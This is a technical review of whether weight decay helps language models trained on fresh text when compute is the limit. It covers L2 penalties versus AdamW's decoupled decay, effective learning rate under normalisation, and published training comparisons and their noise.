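# Weight decay in compute-limited language-model training

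## What weight decay does, and what it means for compute to be the limit

A neural network computes its output from many adjustable numbers, called weights, which training changes step by step so that the output fits the training data better. Weight decay also multiplies the weights at each step by a number slightly below one, such as 0.9999, so every weight shrinks towards zero unless the updates that fit the data counteract this. D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?*, trace the underlying penalty on large weights to Tikhonov's 1943 work on the stability of ill-posed mathematical problems, and name a 1991 paper by Krogh and Hertz as one of the earliest systematic studies for neural networks.

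The original purpose of weight decay was to stop a network from memorising a small dataset. Developers of large language models still use it, although their models train on most of their text only once and have little chance to memorise it. It is not obvious what weight decay does for such models, if anything.

### Pretraining loss, and how much 0.01 is worth

A language model's first and longest stage of training is pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text. The pretraining loss scores those predictions. It is the average, over all tokens, of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next:

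$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

A lower loss is better. A loss of 3 corresponds to a typical probability of $e^{-3}$, about 5%, for the right token. Researchers also quote the perplexity, $e^{L}$, which is about 20 for a loss of 3. This is the uncertainty of choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, treats the two measures as interchangeable and describes pretraining as training a compressor or, equivalently, a predictor. The loss measures pretraining alone and, as Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, does not depend on the later stage of reinforcement learning, which teaches a model to solve problems and act as an assistant.

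Weight decay settings often differ by only 0.01 to 0.03 in this loss. A drop of 0.03 from a total of about 3 lowers perplexity by about 3%, and drops of that size are hard to achieve. In *Rethinking Conventional Wisdom in Machine Learning* (Xiao, 2024), four models with 151 million parameters (weights) that differ only in how training restrains those weights all finish with losses between 2.952 and 2.983. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits a trend to OpenAI's record of its own base models, in which the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. A drop of 0.02 was therefore about a year's progress in that series until recently, though the comparison is rough because OpenAI measured the loss on its own code, not on the text other researchers use.

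The loss also varies by chance, because two runs of the same recipe start from different random weights or read the data in a different order. This variation is tiny in large runs. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (2026) reports three repeats of one recipe for each of two models, with a trillion tokens per run. The losses on held-out text differed by at most 0.04% for one model and 0.064% for the other, which would be 0.001 to 0.002 at a loss of 3. Small runs on little data vary more. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) gives a standard deviation of about 0.008 across five runs of a 300-million-parameter model with 200 million tokens of text. The difference between two such runs has a standard deviation of about 0.012, so a gap of 0.01 means little without repeats.

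### The generalisation gap

What matters in the end is the loss on text that the model has not seen. One can split it into two parts:

$$\text{loss on unseen data} = \text{training loss} + \text{generalisation gap}$$

The generalisation gap is the loss on unseen data minus the loss on the training data. A model overfits when it has learned chance features of its training set, so its training loss is low and its gap is wide. A model underfits when its training loss is still high because the model is too small, or was trained too briefly, to capture the patterns in the data. A regulariser is anything a developer adds to narrow the gap, usually making the fit to the training data somewhat worse.

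Xiao gives an example of that trade-off with ResNet-50, an image classifier, trained on the ImageNet photo collection. Without an L2 penalty (a charge on large weights, defined below), the network classified about 85.6% of its training images correctly but only 70.3% of the test images. With the penalty, training accuracy fell to about 80.7% and test accuracy rose to 76.4%. The gap between training and test accuracy shrank from 15 points to 4, which more than offset the poorer fit to the training images.

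In language-model pretraining, by contrast, the training and test curves in Xiao's runs stay close together throughout, even as he scales model size up by a factor of 500 and compute by a factor of 250,000. This is expected when no text repeats, because each batch is new to the model when it arrives. The loss on that batch, measured before the model updates on it, is therefore already a loss on unseen text.

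### Compute-limited and data-limited training

Training a model of $N$ parameters on $D$ tokens takes roughly $6ND$ arithmetic operations. A developer with a fixed compute budget therefore has to choose between a larger model trained on fewer tokens and a smaller one trained on more. This choice is usually described by the number of tokens per parameter (TPP), $D/N$. The standard compute-optimal ratio, which gives the lowest loss for a given amount of compute, is about 20 TPP. It comes from a 2022 study by Hoffmann and colleagues, often called Chinchilla after its model. Training a model of one billion parameters at 20 TPP uses 20 billion tokens and takes about $1.2 \times 10^{20}$ operations.

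Training is compute-limited when the compute runs out before the fresh text does. The developer then trains on almost every token only once, which is called single-pass or "one-epoch" training. Training is data-limited when the fresh text runs out first and the developer uses the remaining compute to train on the same text repeatedly.

TPP is the ratio of training tokens to model parameters, while the number of passes depends on the size of the corpus. Developers often overtrain small models, meaning they train them well past 20 TPP, because a small model takes less compute to run afterwards. For instance, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, trained a one-billion-parameter model at 140 TPP as well as at 20. Training at 140 TPP takes 140 billion tokens, which would be only 14% of a trillion-token corpus, so no text would need to be repeated.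 An overtrained model can therefore be single-pass. It can also still be compute-limited in the sense used here, since more compute would allow training on more fresh text.

The terminology in the literature is confusing. D'Angelo and colleagues use "over-training" to mean many passes over the same data, whatever the ratio of tokens to parameters, and "under-training" to mean few passes. To illustrate, they trained an image classifier for five million iterations on datasets ranging from 10,000 images (500 passes) to five million (one pass). Compute stayed constant while the amount of data varied, and the generalisation gap vanished with one pass.

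### The L2 penalty under plain gradient descent

There are two ways to pull weights towards zero, and for the simplest training algorithm they are the same. That algorithm is stochastic gradient descent (SGD). At each step it takes a small random batch of data, computes the gradient $\nabla L$ (for each weight, how fast the loss rises as that weight rises), and moves the weights a short way in the opposite direction:

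$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta \nabla L(w_t)$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the length of the step.

An L2 penalty changes the loss. It adds a term that grows with the squared size of the weights, with a coefficient $\lambda$ for its strength:

$$L_\lambda(w) = L(w) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w \rVert^2$$

The gradient of the added term is $\lambda w$. Put that into the SGD step and collect the terms in $w_t$:

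$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta \nabla L(w_t) - \eta\lambda w_t = (1-\eta\lambda)\,w_t - \eta \nabla L(w_t)$$

The last expression describes decoupled weight decay, which multiplies the weights by $1-\eta\lambda$, outside the gradient calculation, and takes an ordinary step on the original loss. *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* (Loshchilov and Hutter, 2017) presents the equality as its first proposition and calls it well known. Because the two methods coincide here, popular software libraries offered the L2 penalty under the label "weight decay", which led to lasting confusion over the names.

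The penalty and weight decay match exactly only for plain SGD. Many versions of SGD add momentum, so each step follows a running average of recent gradients. The penalty's gradient enters that average, which spreads its effect on the weights over later steps, whereas decay acts at once. This difference is minor, but the two methods differ much more with Adam.

### Adam, and why the two methods differ there

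Adam is an optimiser that gives each weight its own step size. It keeps two running averages per weight, one of the gradient $g_t$ and one of its square:

$$m_t = m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\,(g_t - m_{t-1}), \qquad v_t = v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\,(g_t^2 - v_{t-1})$$

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\epsilon}$$

The constants $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ set how far back the averages effectively reach, the hats mark a correction for both averages starting at zero, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Most importantly, the update divides by $\sqrt{\hat v_t}$, the recent typical size of that weight's gradient, so weights with consistently large gradients and weights with small ones move at similar speeds.

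Now add an L2 penalty. The gradient that Adam receives becomes $g_t = \nabla L(w_t) + \lambda w_t$, so the penalty enters both running averages. As *Understanding Decoupled and Early Weight Decay* (2020) puts it, the penalty's gradient turns up in the numerator and the denominator of the step. AdamW, which Loshchilov and Hutter introduced, keeps the penalty out of both. It computes the averages from $\nabla L(w_t)$ alone and shrinks the weights separately:

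$$w_{t+1} = (1-\eta\lambda)\,w_t - \eta\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\epsilon}$$

For example, suppose two weights both equal 1 and $\lambda = 0.1$. Their loss gradients fluctuate around zero, with typical size 10 for the first weight and 1 for the second. The penalty adds $\lambda w = 0.1$ to each gradient. Adam then divides by about 10 for the first weight and about 1 for the second, so the penalty moves them towards zero by about $0.01\eta$ and $0.1\eta$ respectively. AdamW's weight decay moves both by exactly $0.1\eta$.

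The same arithmetic gives a stranger result for a weight whose loss gradients are very small.

| Typical loss gradient | Pull towards zero, Adam with L2 penalty | Pull towards zero, AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | about $0.01\eta$ | $0.1\eta$ |
| 1 | about $0.1\eta$ | $0.1\eta$ |
| 0.001 | about $\eta$ | $0.1\eta$ |

In the last row, the penalty's 0.1 is a hundred times larger than anything from the data, so $\sqrt{\hat v_t}$ is also about 0.1 and Adam divides the penalty by roughly its own size. The weight moves toward zero at nearly the optimiser's full speed, and the data contributes only about a hundredth of the step. A value of $\lambda$ that is mild in AdamW can therefore be drastic as an L2 penalty in Adam, at least for some weights.

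Loshchilov and Hutter prove that no single value of $\lambda$ makes the L2 penalty equivalent to weight decay when the optimiser rescales different weights' gradients by different amounts. Decay pulls each weight in proportion to the weight itself, while the penalty's pull also depends on the rescaling, which one coefficient cannot cancel for every weight. Loshchilov and Hutter do find an exact match for a simplified optimiser that divides each weight's gradient by a fixed number $s_i$. Decay is then equivalent to a penalty that multiplies each squared weight by $s_i$, so it restrains the weights with large gradients more than an ordinary L2 penalty would. Adam changes its divisors at every step, so this equivalence is only a guide to intuition.

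In their experiments, AdamW's test error was 15% lower, in relative terms, than that of Adam with an L2 penalty. But they trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet32x32 for 100 to 1,800 passes over the data, so the result is strong evidence about data-limited training. Language-model developers still adopted AdamW, and *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a survey, describes it as the standard reference optimiser for language models.

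### Two conventions for λ

Papers report $\lambda$ in two conventions that can differ by a factor of a thousand. Loshchilov and Hutter originally multiplied the weights by $1-\lambda$ at each step. *Source code for torch.optim.adamw*, from PyTorch, the most common software framework in the field, multiplies them by $1-\eta\lambda$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. With $\eta = 0.001$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, the PyTorch version removes 0.01% of a weight per step. The original version would remove 10%, and about half the weight would be gone in seven steps. MosaicML's *Source code for composer.optim.decoupled_weight_decay* does not scale the decay by the learning rate, so it advises much smaller values of $\lambda$.

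Converting between the conventions is easy for a single run, since the original $\lambda$ equals PyTorch's $\eta\lambda$. *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (2025) notes that the difference matters when the learning rate changes. Halving $\eta$ in PyTorch also halves the shrinkage per step, but leaves it unchanged in the original convention. A sweep over learning rates at fixed $\lambda$ is therefore a different experiment in each. Varying the learning rate during a run, as is usual, makes less difference because the original method also multiplies the decay by the schedule, though not by the base learning rate, according to the documentation of Optax, another optimiser library.

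Papers use the same name for different kinds of weight decay. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) calls the original convention "independent" weight decay and PyTorch's "coupled", because PyTorch ties the decay to the learning rate. *Navigating LLM Valley* uses "coupled" for an L2 penalty inside Adam, which is a different method. When Xiao reports "coupled weight decay" of 0.1, the common default for language models, he appears to mean AdamW in the PyTorch convention, since he tests the L2 penalty separately. A PyTorch forum user notes in *Weight_decay in torch.Adam* that the `weight_decay` setting of plain Adam looks like a standard L2 penalty in the code, while the setting of the same name in AdamW is decoupled, so a paper that mentions only "Adam with weight decay 0.1" may have used either.

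### One question or two

Whether weight decay helps when compute is the limit is therefore two questions. The first is whether adding $\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2$ to the loss gives a better language model, and the second is whether multiplying the weights by $1-\eta\lambda$ at each AdamW step does. Under plain SGD the answers would have to agree, but under Adam the effect of the decay can't be inferred from a result for the penalty.

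In single-pass training the generalisation gap is close to zero, so a lower loss on unseen text has to come almost entirely from a lower training loss. The penalty on ResNet-50 instead worsened the fit to the training data and narrowed the gap. A method that improves the fit must be changing how the optimiser moves, for example through the effective learning rate (the size of a step relative to the size of the weights).

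## The theoretical case that an underfitting model needs no regulariser

The main theoretical argument against weight decay in compute-limited training is that a language model that sees its data once has almost no generalisation gap, so a regulariser would worsen its fit without any benefit. The argument is right about the gap, but whether a regulariser worsens the fit depends on how it acts, and it is doubtful that weight decay does.

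### The argument step by step

A regulariser can lower the loss on unseen text only by lowering the training loss or the generalisation gap. In single-pass training the loss on each new batch is already a loss on unseen text, and the same holds for its gradient. If $w_t$ stands for the weights just before step $t$ and $x_t$ for the fresh batch that arrives at that step, then on average

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,\ell(w_t; x_t)\,] = L_{\text{test}}(w_t), \qquad \mathbb{E}\,[\,\nabla \ell(w_t; x_t)\,] = \nabla L_{\text{test}}(w_t)$$

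The second equation matters more, since it means that every step is a noisy step down the test loss. Both equations fail on a second pass through the data, because the weights have already adjusted to $x_t$, including its chance features.

When there is no gap between training and test loss, a regulariser that works by narrowing that gap has no benefit. It still pulls the weights away from where training on the data alone would take them, which raises both losses by the same amount.

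*The Deep Bootstrap Framework* (Nakkiran, Neyshabur and Sedghi, 2020) puts a similar idea more formally. It compares a "Real World", in which the optimiser reuses a fixed training set, with an "Ideal World", in which it descends the test loss directly. Real World test error is the Ideal World test error plus the gap between the two. Single-pass training already takes place in the Ideal World, so the gap is zero by construction and test error depends only on how fast the optimiser lowers the loss on fresh data. On this view, a regulariser could help only by speeding up optimisation.

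### From Komatsuzaki to Xiao

*The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning* (Bottou and Bousquet, 2007) distinguishes learning limited by data from learning limited by compute. It splits a model's excess error into three parts. Approximation error arises because the model family can't represent the best function, estimation error because the sample is finite, and optimisation error because training stops early. When data is the limit, a developer can train until the optimisation error is negligible, and the strength of the regulariser trades approximation error against estimation error. When compute is the limit, some optimisation error remains, and the choice of optimiser affects the model's performance on new data.

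Komatsuzaki (2019), in *One Epoch Is All You Need*, applied similar reasoning to language models when many passes over the training data were normal. He lists 100 passes for the first GPT model and 40 for BERT. He advised enlarging the dataset until no sample repeats and removing every regulariser. He argued that sampling without repeats from a very large corpus is practically the same as sampling from the test distribution, so regularisation would only slow training. But his experiment tested only one regulariser, dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training.

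Xiao calls the data-limited setting "generalization-centric" and the compute-limited setting "scaling-centric". The main problem is the generalisation gap in the first setting and a training loss that is still falling when training ends in the second. He places language-model pretraining in the scaling-centric setting and remarks that it may be obvious to many that regularisation is unnecessary there. But he also distinguishes the L2 penalty from weight decay. In his four training runs, the penalty barely changed the loss while weight decay lowered it, a difference that does not follow from a general argument against regularisers.

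Much of the theory of weight decay is of little help for compute-limited training. *A Theoretical Analysis of Generalization Dynamics in Neural Networks under Gradient Descent* (2026), for instance, studies an L2 penalty on a fixed training set once gradient descent has come close to weights that minimise the training loss, and a compute-limited run stops well before that point.

### A one-weight example

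The cost of the pull is easy to calculate for a single weight. Suppose the loss is a parabola with its minimum at $w^*$:

$$L(w) = \frac{h}{2}(w - w^*)^2, \qquad h = 0.01$$

The curvature $h$ sets how quickly the gradient grows with distance from the minimum. A curvature of 0.01 is low, so the weight learns slowly. Start at zero and take 100 steps of plain gradient descent with step size $\eta = 1$. Each step covers 1% of the remaining distance, so after 100 steps the weight has covered

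$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%$$

of the way to its optimum. The model underfits, because training ended too soon.

Now add an L2 penalty with $\lambda = 0.01$. Under plain gradient descent this is the same as weight decay, and the update becomes

$$w_{t+1} = (1 - h - \lambda)\,w_t + h\,w^* = 0.98\,w_t + 0.01\,w^*$$

Two things have changed. The weight now heads for $\frac{h}{h+\lambda}w^*$, which is only half way to the optimum, and it approaches that point somewhat faster. After 100 steps it has covered

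$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 - 0.98^{100}\right) \approx 43\%$$

The excess loss is proportional to the square of the remaining distance. Without the penalty, it falls to 13% of its starting value ($0.37^2$); with the penalty, it falls to 32% ($0.57^2$), which is 2.4 times as large.

The penalty does the most damage in directions of low curvature, which are also those that a short training run has learned least. A weight with curvature 1 would still converge towards 99% of its optimal value under the same penalty.

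The penalty would help if training data were scarce. Suppose that $w^* = 1$ is the best value for a small training set, that the best value for unseen data is 0.6, and that training runs until the weight settles. The weight settles at 1 without the penalty, which is 0.4 too high, and at 0.5 with it, which is only 0.1 too low. The penalty therefore reduces the excess loss on unseen data to a sixteenth of what it would otherwise be. Single-pass training removes this benefit because each gradient points, on average, towards the optimum for unseen data.

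### What the example takes for granted

In this example, the regulariser changes the objective but not the step size. The general argument also assumes that weight decay acts by changing what the optimiser minimises, and that the path of optimisation otherwise stays the same. The second assumption can easily fail, because an underfitting model is very sensitive to the step size. The table below extends the example with a milder penalty and a doubled step.

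| L2 penalty $\lambda$ | Step size $\eta$ | Distance covered in 100 steps | Excess loss left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 63% | 13% |
| 0.01 | 1 | 43% | 32% |
| 0.001 | 1 | 61% | 15% |
| 0.001 | 2 | 81% | 3.6% |
| 0 | 2 | 87% | 1.8% |

The mild penalty alone does slight harm. If it also doubled the effective step size, the excess loss would be about a quarter of that in the first row. Doubling the learning rate without the penalty would reduce the loss further, so a comparison of training with and without decay depends heavily on how well the developer tuned the learning rate in each case.

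For an isolated weight, a penalty has no way of doubling the step. In a real network it does, because of normalisation layers.

### Scale invariance

A normalisation layer brings the numbers passing through a network to a standard size. Layer normalisation, for example, takes the vector $Wx$ that a weight matrix $W$ produces from an input $x$, subtracts the mean of its entries and divides by their standard deviation. Doubling $W$ doubles the entries, the mean and the standard deviation, so the result stays the same. If the network uses $Wx$ nowhere else, the loss stays the same too, for any positive $\alpha$:

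$$L(\alpha W) = L(W)$$

This property is called scale invariance, and *L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization* (van Laarhoven, 2017) works out what it means for regularisation. The output depends only on the direction of $W$, so shrinking the matrix can't make the function simpler or limit the model's capacity. Scaling $W$ down can make the L2 penalty arbitrarily small without changing the fit. The penalty therefore has no regularising effect on such a matrix, and in principle it does not worsen the best achievable fit either.

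The size of the matrix does affect training. Differentiating the equation above with respect to $W$ gives

$$\nabla L(\alpha W) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\nabla L(W)$$

so halving the matrix doubles its gradient. An SGD step is then twice as long, on a matrix half the size, and turns it about four times as far. The effective learning rate for SGD is accordingly $\eta/\lVert W\rVert^2$. Adam divides out the size of the gradient, so its step keeps the same length and turns the smaller matrix twice as far, which gives $\eta/\lVert W\rVert$. In both cases weight decay raises the effective learning rate by keeping the matrix small. As van Laarhoven remarks, this runs against the intuition that regularisation makes a model more stable.

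Without decay the matrix tends to grow. Differentiating $L(\alpha W) = L(W)$ with respect to $\alpha$, at $\alpha = 1$, shows that the gradient is at right angles to the weights. By Pythagoras, every plain SGD step then makes the matrix longer:

$$\lVert W_{t+1}\rVert^2 = \lVert W_t\rVert^2 + \eta^2 \lVert \nabla L(W_t)\rVert^2$$

The effective learning rate therefore falls throughout training, on top of any learning-rate schedule. With weight decay, the shrinkage eventually balances the growth in the weight norm. Van Laarhoven estimates that under SGD the norm settles at around $(\eta/\lambda)^{1/4}$. Dividing $\eta$ by the square of this norm gives an effective learning rate of about $\sqrt{\eta\lambda}$, which depends on $\lambda$ as much as on $\eta$.

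His experiments on CIFAR-10, a small set of labelled photographs, fit this account. Test error was roughly constant across settings of $\eta$ and $\lambda$ that gave the same effective learning rate, and when he reset the norm to 1 after every step, $\lambda$ had almost no influence. *Three Mechanisms of Weight Decay Regularization* (2018) reports that without decay, growing weights cut the effective learning rate tenfold over the first 50 passes through the data, while with decay it stayed roughly constant within each stage of the learning-rate schedule. Both studies trained networks on repeated data, so their results are good evidence about how decay acts, but not about whether single-pass training benefits from it.

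Under scale invariance, weight decay also differs from an L2 penalty inside Adam. Van Laarhoven notes that layer normalisation cancels a change of scale only if the whole matrix changes by the same factor. Weight decay meets this condition because it multiplies every entry by $1 - \eta\lambda$. With an L2 penalty, as the previous section showed, Adam pulls each weight towards zero by a different proportion, which changes the direction of the matrix and therefore the function.

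### Where size still matters

Language models are only partly scale invariant. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining*, point to the usual layout of a transformer, the standard language-model architecture. Each block normalises its input, processes it, and adds the result to a running vector $h$:

$$h^{\ell+1} = h^{\ell} + \mathrm{FFN}\big(\mathrm{Norm}(h^{\ell})\big)$$

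Here FFN is the block's small feed-forward network. Because the normalisation comes first, shrinking the last matrix in the block makes the block's contribution smaller relative to $h$, which changes the predictions. The effect is even more direct in the output layer, which turns the final vector into a score for each possible token. Halving its weights halves all the scores and makes every prediction less confident. In these places decay can worsen the fit, as in the underfitting argument.

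Scale invariance does not explain another of Liu and colleagues' results. They trained sets of runs with the same effective learning rate but different learning rates and weight norms, and measured how much the losses differed within each set. The average difference was 0.0023 with their standard architecture. It rose to 0.0052 when they removed the normalisation inside the attention layers, and to 0.0184 when they also fixed the adjustable multipliers in the remaining normalisation layers. Fixing those multipliers makes the network more scale invariant, so the losses should have moved closer together. The effective learning rate seems to describe the effect of decay better than the mathematics behind it justifies, and nobody has explained why.

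Attention layers, which let a model combine information from different positions in the text, are another exception. They multiply pairs of weight matrices, such as the "query" and "key" matrices $W_Q$ and $W_K$, and only the product $W_K^\top W_Q$ affects the output. For any product $M = AB$, the smallest possible L2 penalty on the two factors is

$$\min_{AB = M} \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\lVert A\rVert^2 + \lVert B\rVert^2\right) = \sum_i \sigma_i(M)$$

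where the $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of $M$, its strengths along its separate directions. A penalty on their sum tends to push the weakest ones to zero, which lowers the rank of $M$, the number of independent directions it can respond to. That is a true loss of capacity. Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald (2024), in *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers*, found significantly lower ranks with weight decay, even when every training example was new. They report that this can damage language models, and that it helps to set the decay for attention layers separately.

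The loss of capacity depends on $\lambda$ and looks small at ordinary settings. In the one-billion-parameter models that Han and colleagues trained, the attention matrices stayed close to full rank at the default weight decay. Stronger decay lowered the rank of the query-key product, but the other product, which carries content from one position to another, stayed close to full rank even at $\lambda = 1$.

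### AdamW as a limit on each weight

Outside the scale-invariant layers, Adam with an L2 penalty minimises the penalised loss. AdamW's objective is less obvious, because the decay is not part of the gradient.

Xie and Li (2024), in *Implicit Bias of AdamW*, show that AdamW in effect minimises the original loss subject to a limit on the size of each weight:

$$\min_w L(w) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |w_i| \le \frac{1}{\lambda} \ \text{ for every weight } i$$

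Adam divides each weight's gradient by its recent typical size, so the weight's steps average at most about $\eta$. Decay removes $\eta\lambda|w|$ per step, which matches that limit when $|w| = 1/\lambda$. A weight beyond that size shrinks even if a larger value would fit the data better.

The theorem applies if AdamW converges, each step uses the whole training set, $\beta_1 \le \beta_2$, and the learning rate never rises but has an infinite sum over all steps. The weights then converge to a point that meets the standard first-order conditions for a minimum under the limit. If the loss is convex (bowl-shaped), that point is the constrained minimum.

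Unlike an L2 penalty, which shifts the solution for every weight that isn't already zero, a limit of this kind has no effect on a solution that lies inside it. At the common setting $\lambda = 0.1$, the limit is 10. A matrix with 1,000 inputs typically starts with weights of around $1/\sqrt{1000}$, or 0.03, some 300 times smaller. Even without decay, a weight would need 10,000 full-size steps in the same direction at $\eta = 0.001$ to reach 10. If decay did nothing except impose this limit, it would hardly constrain a language model. Xie and Li tested the prediction on a small transformer with $\lambda$ at 1 and 2, ten to twenty times the usual value, over 12,800 passes through the data. With suitable values of $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$, the largest weight stayed near or below $1/\lambda$.

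Noise complicates this reading. In ordinary training each gradient comes from a small batch and consists mostly of noise. Xie and Li point out that Adam's divisor then reflects the noise, so the average step is much shorter than $\eta$ and weights are unlikely to reach the limit. Decay balances the data at a smaller size instead. If the noise in a weight's gradient has standard deviation $\sigma$, much larger than the average gradient, the balance is approximately

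$$\frac{\nabla L(w)}{\sigma} + \lambda w = 0 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \nabla L(w) + \lambda\sigma w = 0$$

This is the condition for minimising the loss with an L2 penalty of strength $\lambda\sigma$. If $\lambda = 0.1$ and $\sigma = 0.01$, the strength is 0.001, which is the mild penalty in the table above. So weight decay probably shifts the objective somewhat in real training, and the first assumption of the underfitting argument is partly right.

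Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Cautious Weight Decay*, tried to remove that shift by applying decay to a weight only when the optimiser's own update is already moving it towards zero. If training converges, it reaches a point where the gradient of the original loss is zero. This version generally reached a lower validation loss than standard decay in language models of 338 million to 2 billion parameters, whereas it should have lost the benefit of decay if that benefit came from changing the objective. Skipping some of the decay also makes it weaker overall, but that can't fully explain the result, because in the 338-million-parameter models the new version still did better when each method used its best $\lambda$. The shift in the objective looks like a drawback of weight decay, and any benefit must come from its effect on the path training takes.

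### What the theory rules out

In theory, weight decay cannot help a model trained on fresh text by narrowing the generalisation gap, which is the textbook explanation of its benefit. D'Angelo and colleagues found almost no gap in language models trained without weight decay, and a lower training loss in those trained with it.

The theory does not predict how large the gain should be, or even that there should be one. Decay keeps the effective learning rate higher, which helps only if the rate would otherwise have been too low. It also worsens the fit somewhat in layers where the size of the weights matters. There is less reason to expect a net gain from an L2 penalty inside Adam, because it shrinks weights unevenly and so disturbs even the scale-invariant matrices. Experiments are needed to measure the combined effect at a given model size and training length.

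## Training runs with and without weight decay

The most direct test of weight decay is to train the same language model on fresh text twice, once with λ at zero and once at a normal setting, and compare the final losses. Several groups have done this or something close to it. Most found a lower loss with decay, and those that give a figure report a reduction of 0.02 to 0.03. But one of the largest comparisons found no gain, and few of the groups retuned the learning rate for the run without decay.

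### Early observations

The idea that weight decay might help a network fit its training data is older than language models. D'Angelo and colleagues trace it to AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier whose developers noticed that weight decay also lowered the training error, which a pure regulariser should not do.

In an early comparison for language models, the 2022 Chinchilla study, Hoffmann and colleagues trained with both Adam and AdamW. AdamW moved ahead only after about 80% of the training steps, so a comparison at the halfway point would have suggested that weight decay was harmful. By the end, AdamW's training loss was about 0.02 lower. Hoffmann and colleagues mentioned this briefly and did not explain it.

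### A smaller replication

D'Angelo and colleagues reproduced the effect on the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 small. They trained it on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, for 50,000 steps of about 65,500 tokens each, or 3.3 billion tokens in total (26 TPP). They drew each batch at random from the whole collection, so some passages repeated, but the training was close to single-pass. They used AdamW with a learning rate that peaked at 0.0006 and then fell tfold, and set λ to 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Both runs with weight decay had a higher loss than the run without it earlier in training, and a lower loss at the end.

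They then checked whether a smaller generalisation gap could account for this. In both this model and one with 774 million parameters, the gap stayed close to zero for all three values of λ, including in the runs without decay. Models with the same training loss also had the same validation loss, whatever their λ. The paper that introduced GPT-3 had justified its weight decay of 0.1 as providing "a small amount of regularization", but in these runs there was almost no gap for regularisation to reduce. The gain came entirely from a better fit to the training data.

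Three variations on the experiment help to narrow down the cause:

- With SGD plus momentum in place of AdamW, decay improved the loss by a similar amount, so the effect does not depend on Adam's rescaling of gradients.
- Applying decay to the multipliers in the normalisation layers as well made no difference at λ = 0.1 but gave worse results at 0.3. This fits the theory, since those multipliers are among the weights whose size affects the output.
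- In the single-pass version of their image-classification experiment, decay seemed to speed up training and gave slightly better accuracy.

The main comparison used the same learning rate for every λ, which may have put the run without decay at a disadvantage. D'Angelo and colleagues partly addressed this in a second set of runs, where they tried learning rates of 0.0003, 0.0006 and 0.001 with each λ. They also lengthened the passages from 256 to 1,024 tokens, which quadrupled the number of training tokens, and stored the weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that saves memory but keeps only seven bits for the fraction.

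In bfloat16, with a learning rate of 0.001 and no decay, the loss rose sharply late in training in all three repeats and never recovered. The same run in 32-bit precision was stable. Lower rates were stable in bfloat16 but ended with a higher loss, and the best result came from 0.001 with decay. Decay therefore kept its advantage in a small search over learning rates, though partly because it made the highest rate usable. Since 0.001 was the highest rate tested, the search does not show what the best rate is with or without decay.

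### Xiao's four runs

Xiao tested the L2 penalty and weight decay separately and together, in four models with 151 million parameters. He trained them on C4, a cleaned collection of web text. Most of his models train at 20 TPP, which for this size would be about 3 billion tokens. The final losses on held-out text were:

| | No L2 penalty | L2 penalty |
|---|---|---|
| No weight decay | 2.980 | 2.975 |
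| Weight decay | 2.952 | 2.983 |

Weight decay alone lowered the loss by 0.028, and the penalty alone lowered it by 0.005. The model with both finished at 2.983, the worst of the four, so adding the penalty cancelled the whole gain from decay. If the two effects had added up, that model would have finished at 2.947.

An L2 penalty with a coefficient of 0.0001 helped his ResNet-50 image classifier by narrowing its wide generalisation gap. His language models had no visible gap with or without the penalty.

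He does not mention retuning the learning rate for each of the four models. In another experiment, he swept the learning rate without weight decay to see how far the best rate lies below the highest stable one, but he did not use that sweep to compare the best losses with and without decay.

### How much of this could be chance

Xiao trained one model of each kind, so some of the differences in the table may be due to chance. Liu and colleagues measured this random variation in a model of similar size, with 124 million parameters, trained with AdamW on the web dataset FineWeb. When they repeated the same run several times, pairs of runs differed by 0.0111 on average if only the random starting weights changed, and by 0.0162 if only the order of the data changed.

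These figures are not differences in final loss. For each pair of runs $i$ and $j$, Liu and colleagues smoothed the two training-loss curves, took the absolute gap between them at every step $k$ after the warmup, and averaged over those $T$ steps:

$$d_{ij} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k} \left| L_{i,k} - L_{j,k} \right|$$

The average therefore includes the middle of training, when the learning rate is high and the weights are still changing a lot. When the data order changes, the average also includes differences that arise because the two runs train on different text at the same step. The final losses of two runs on the same held-out text probably differ by less. In the much longer runs described in the first section, with a trillion tokens each, repeats differed by only 0.001 to 0.002.

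Suppose, to be pessimistic, that final losses do vary by this much. If the differences follow a normal distribution, an average absolute gap of 0.0111 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.014, and 0.0162 to about 0.020. Xiao's gain of 0.028 from weight decay is then between 1.4 and 2 standard deviations, which is suggestive but could be chance. The 0.005 from the L2 penalty is well within the noise, and Hoffmann and colleagues' 0.02 would not be convincing by itself either.

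A researcher can avoid most of this noise by giving both runs the same starting weights and the same data in the same order. Liu and colleagues did so in all their comparisons. One compared a 124-million-parameter model trained with and without decay at the same learning rate. As in the Chinchilla study, the run with decay had the higher loss at first, but its loss fell below the other run's in the last phase of training and finished lower. The late timing of this gain is related to the falling learning rate, which the experiments on matched learning rates examine in detail.

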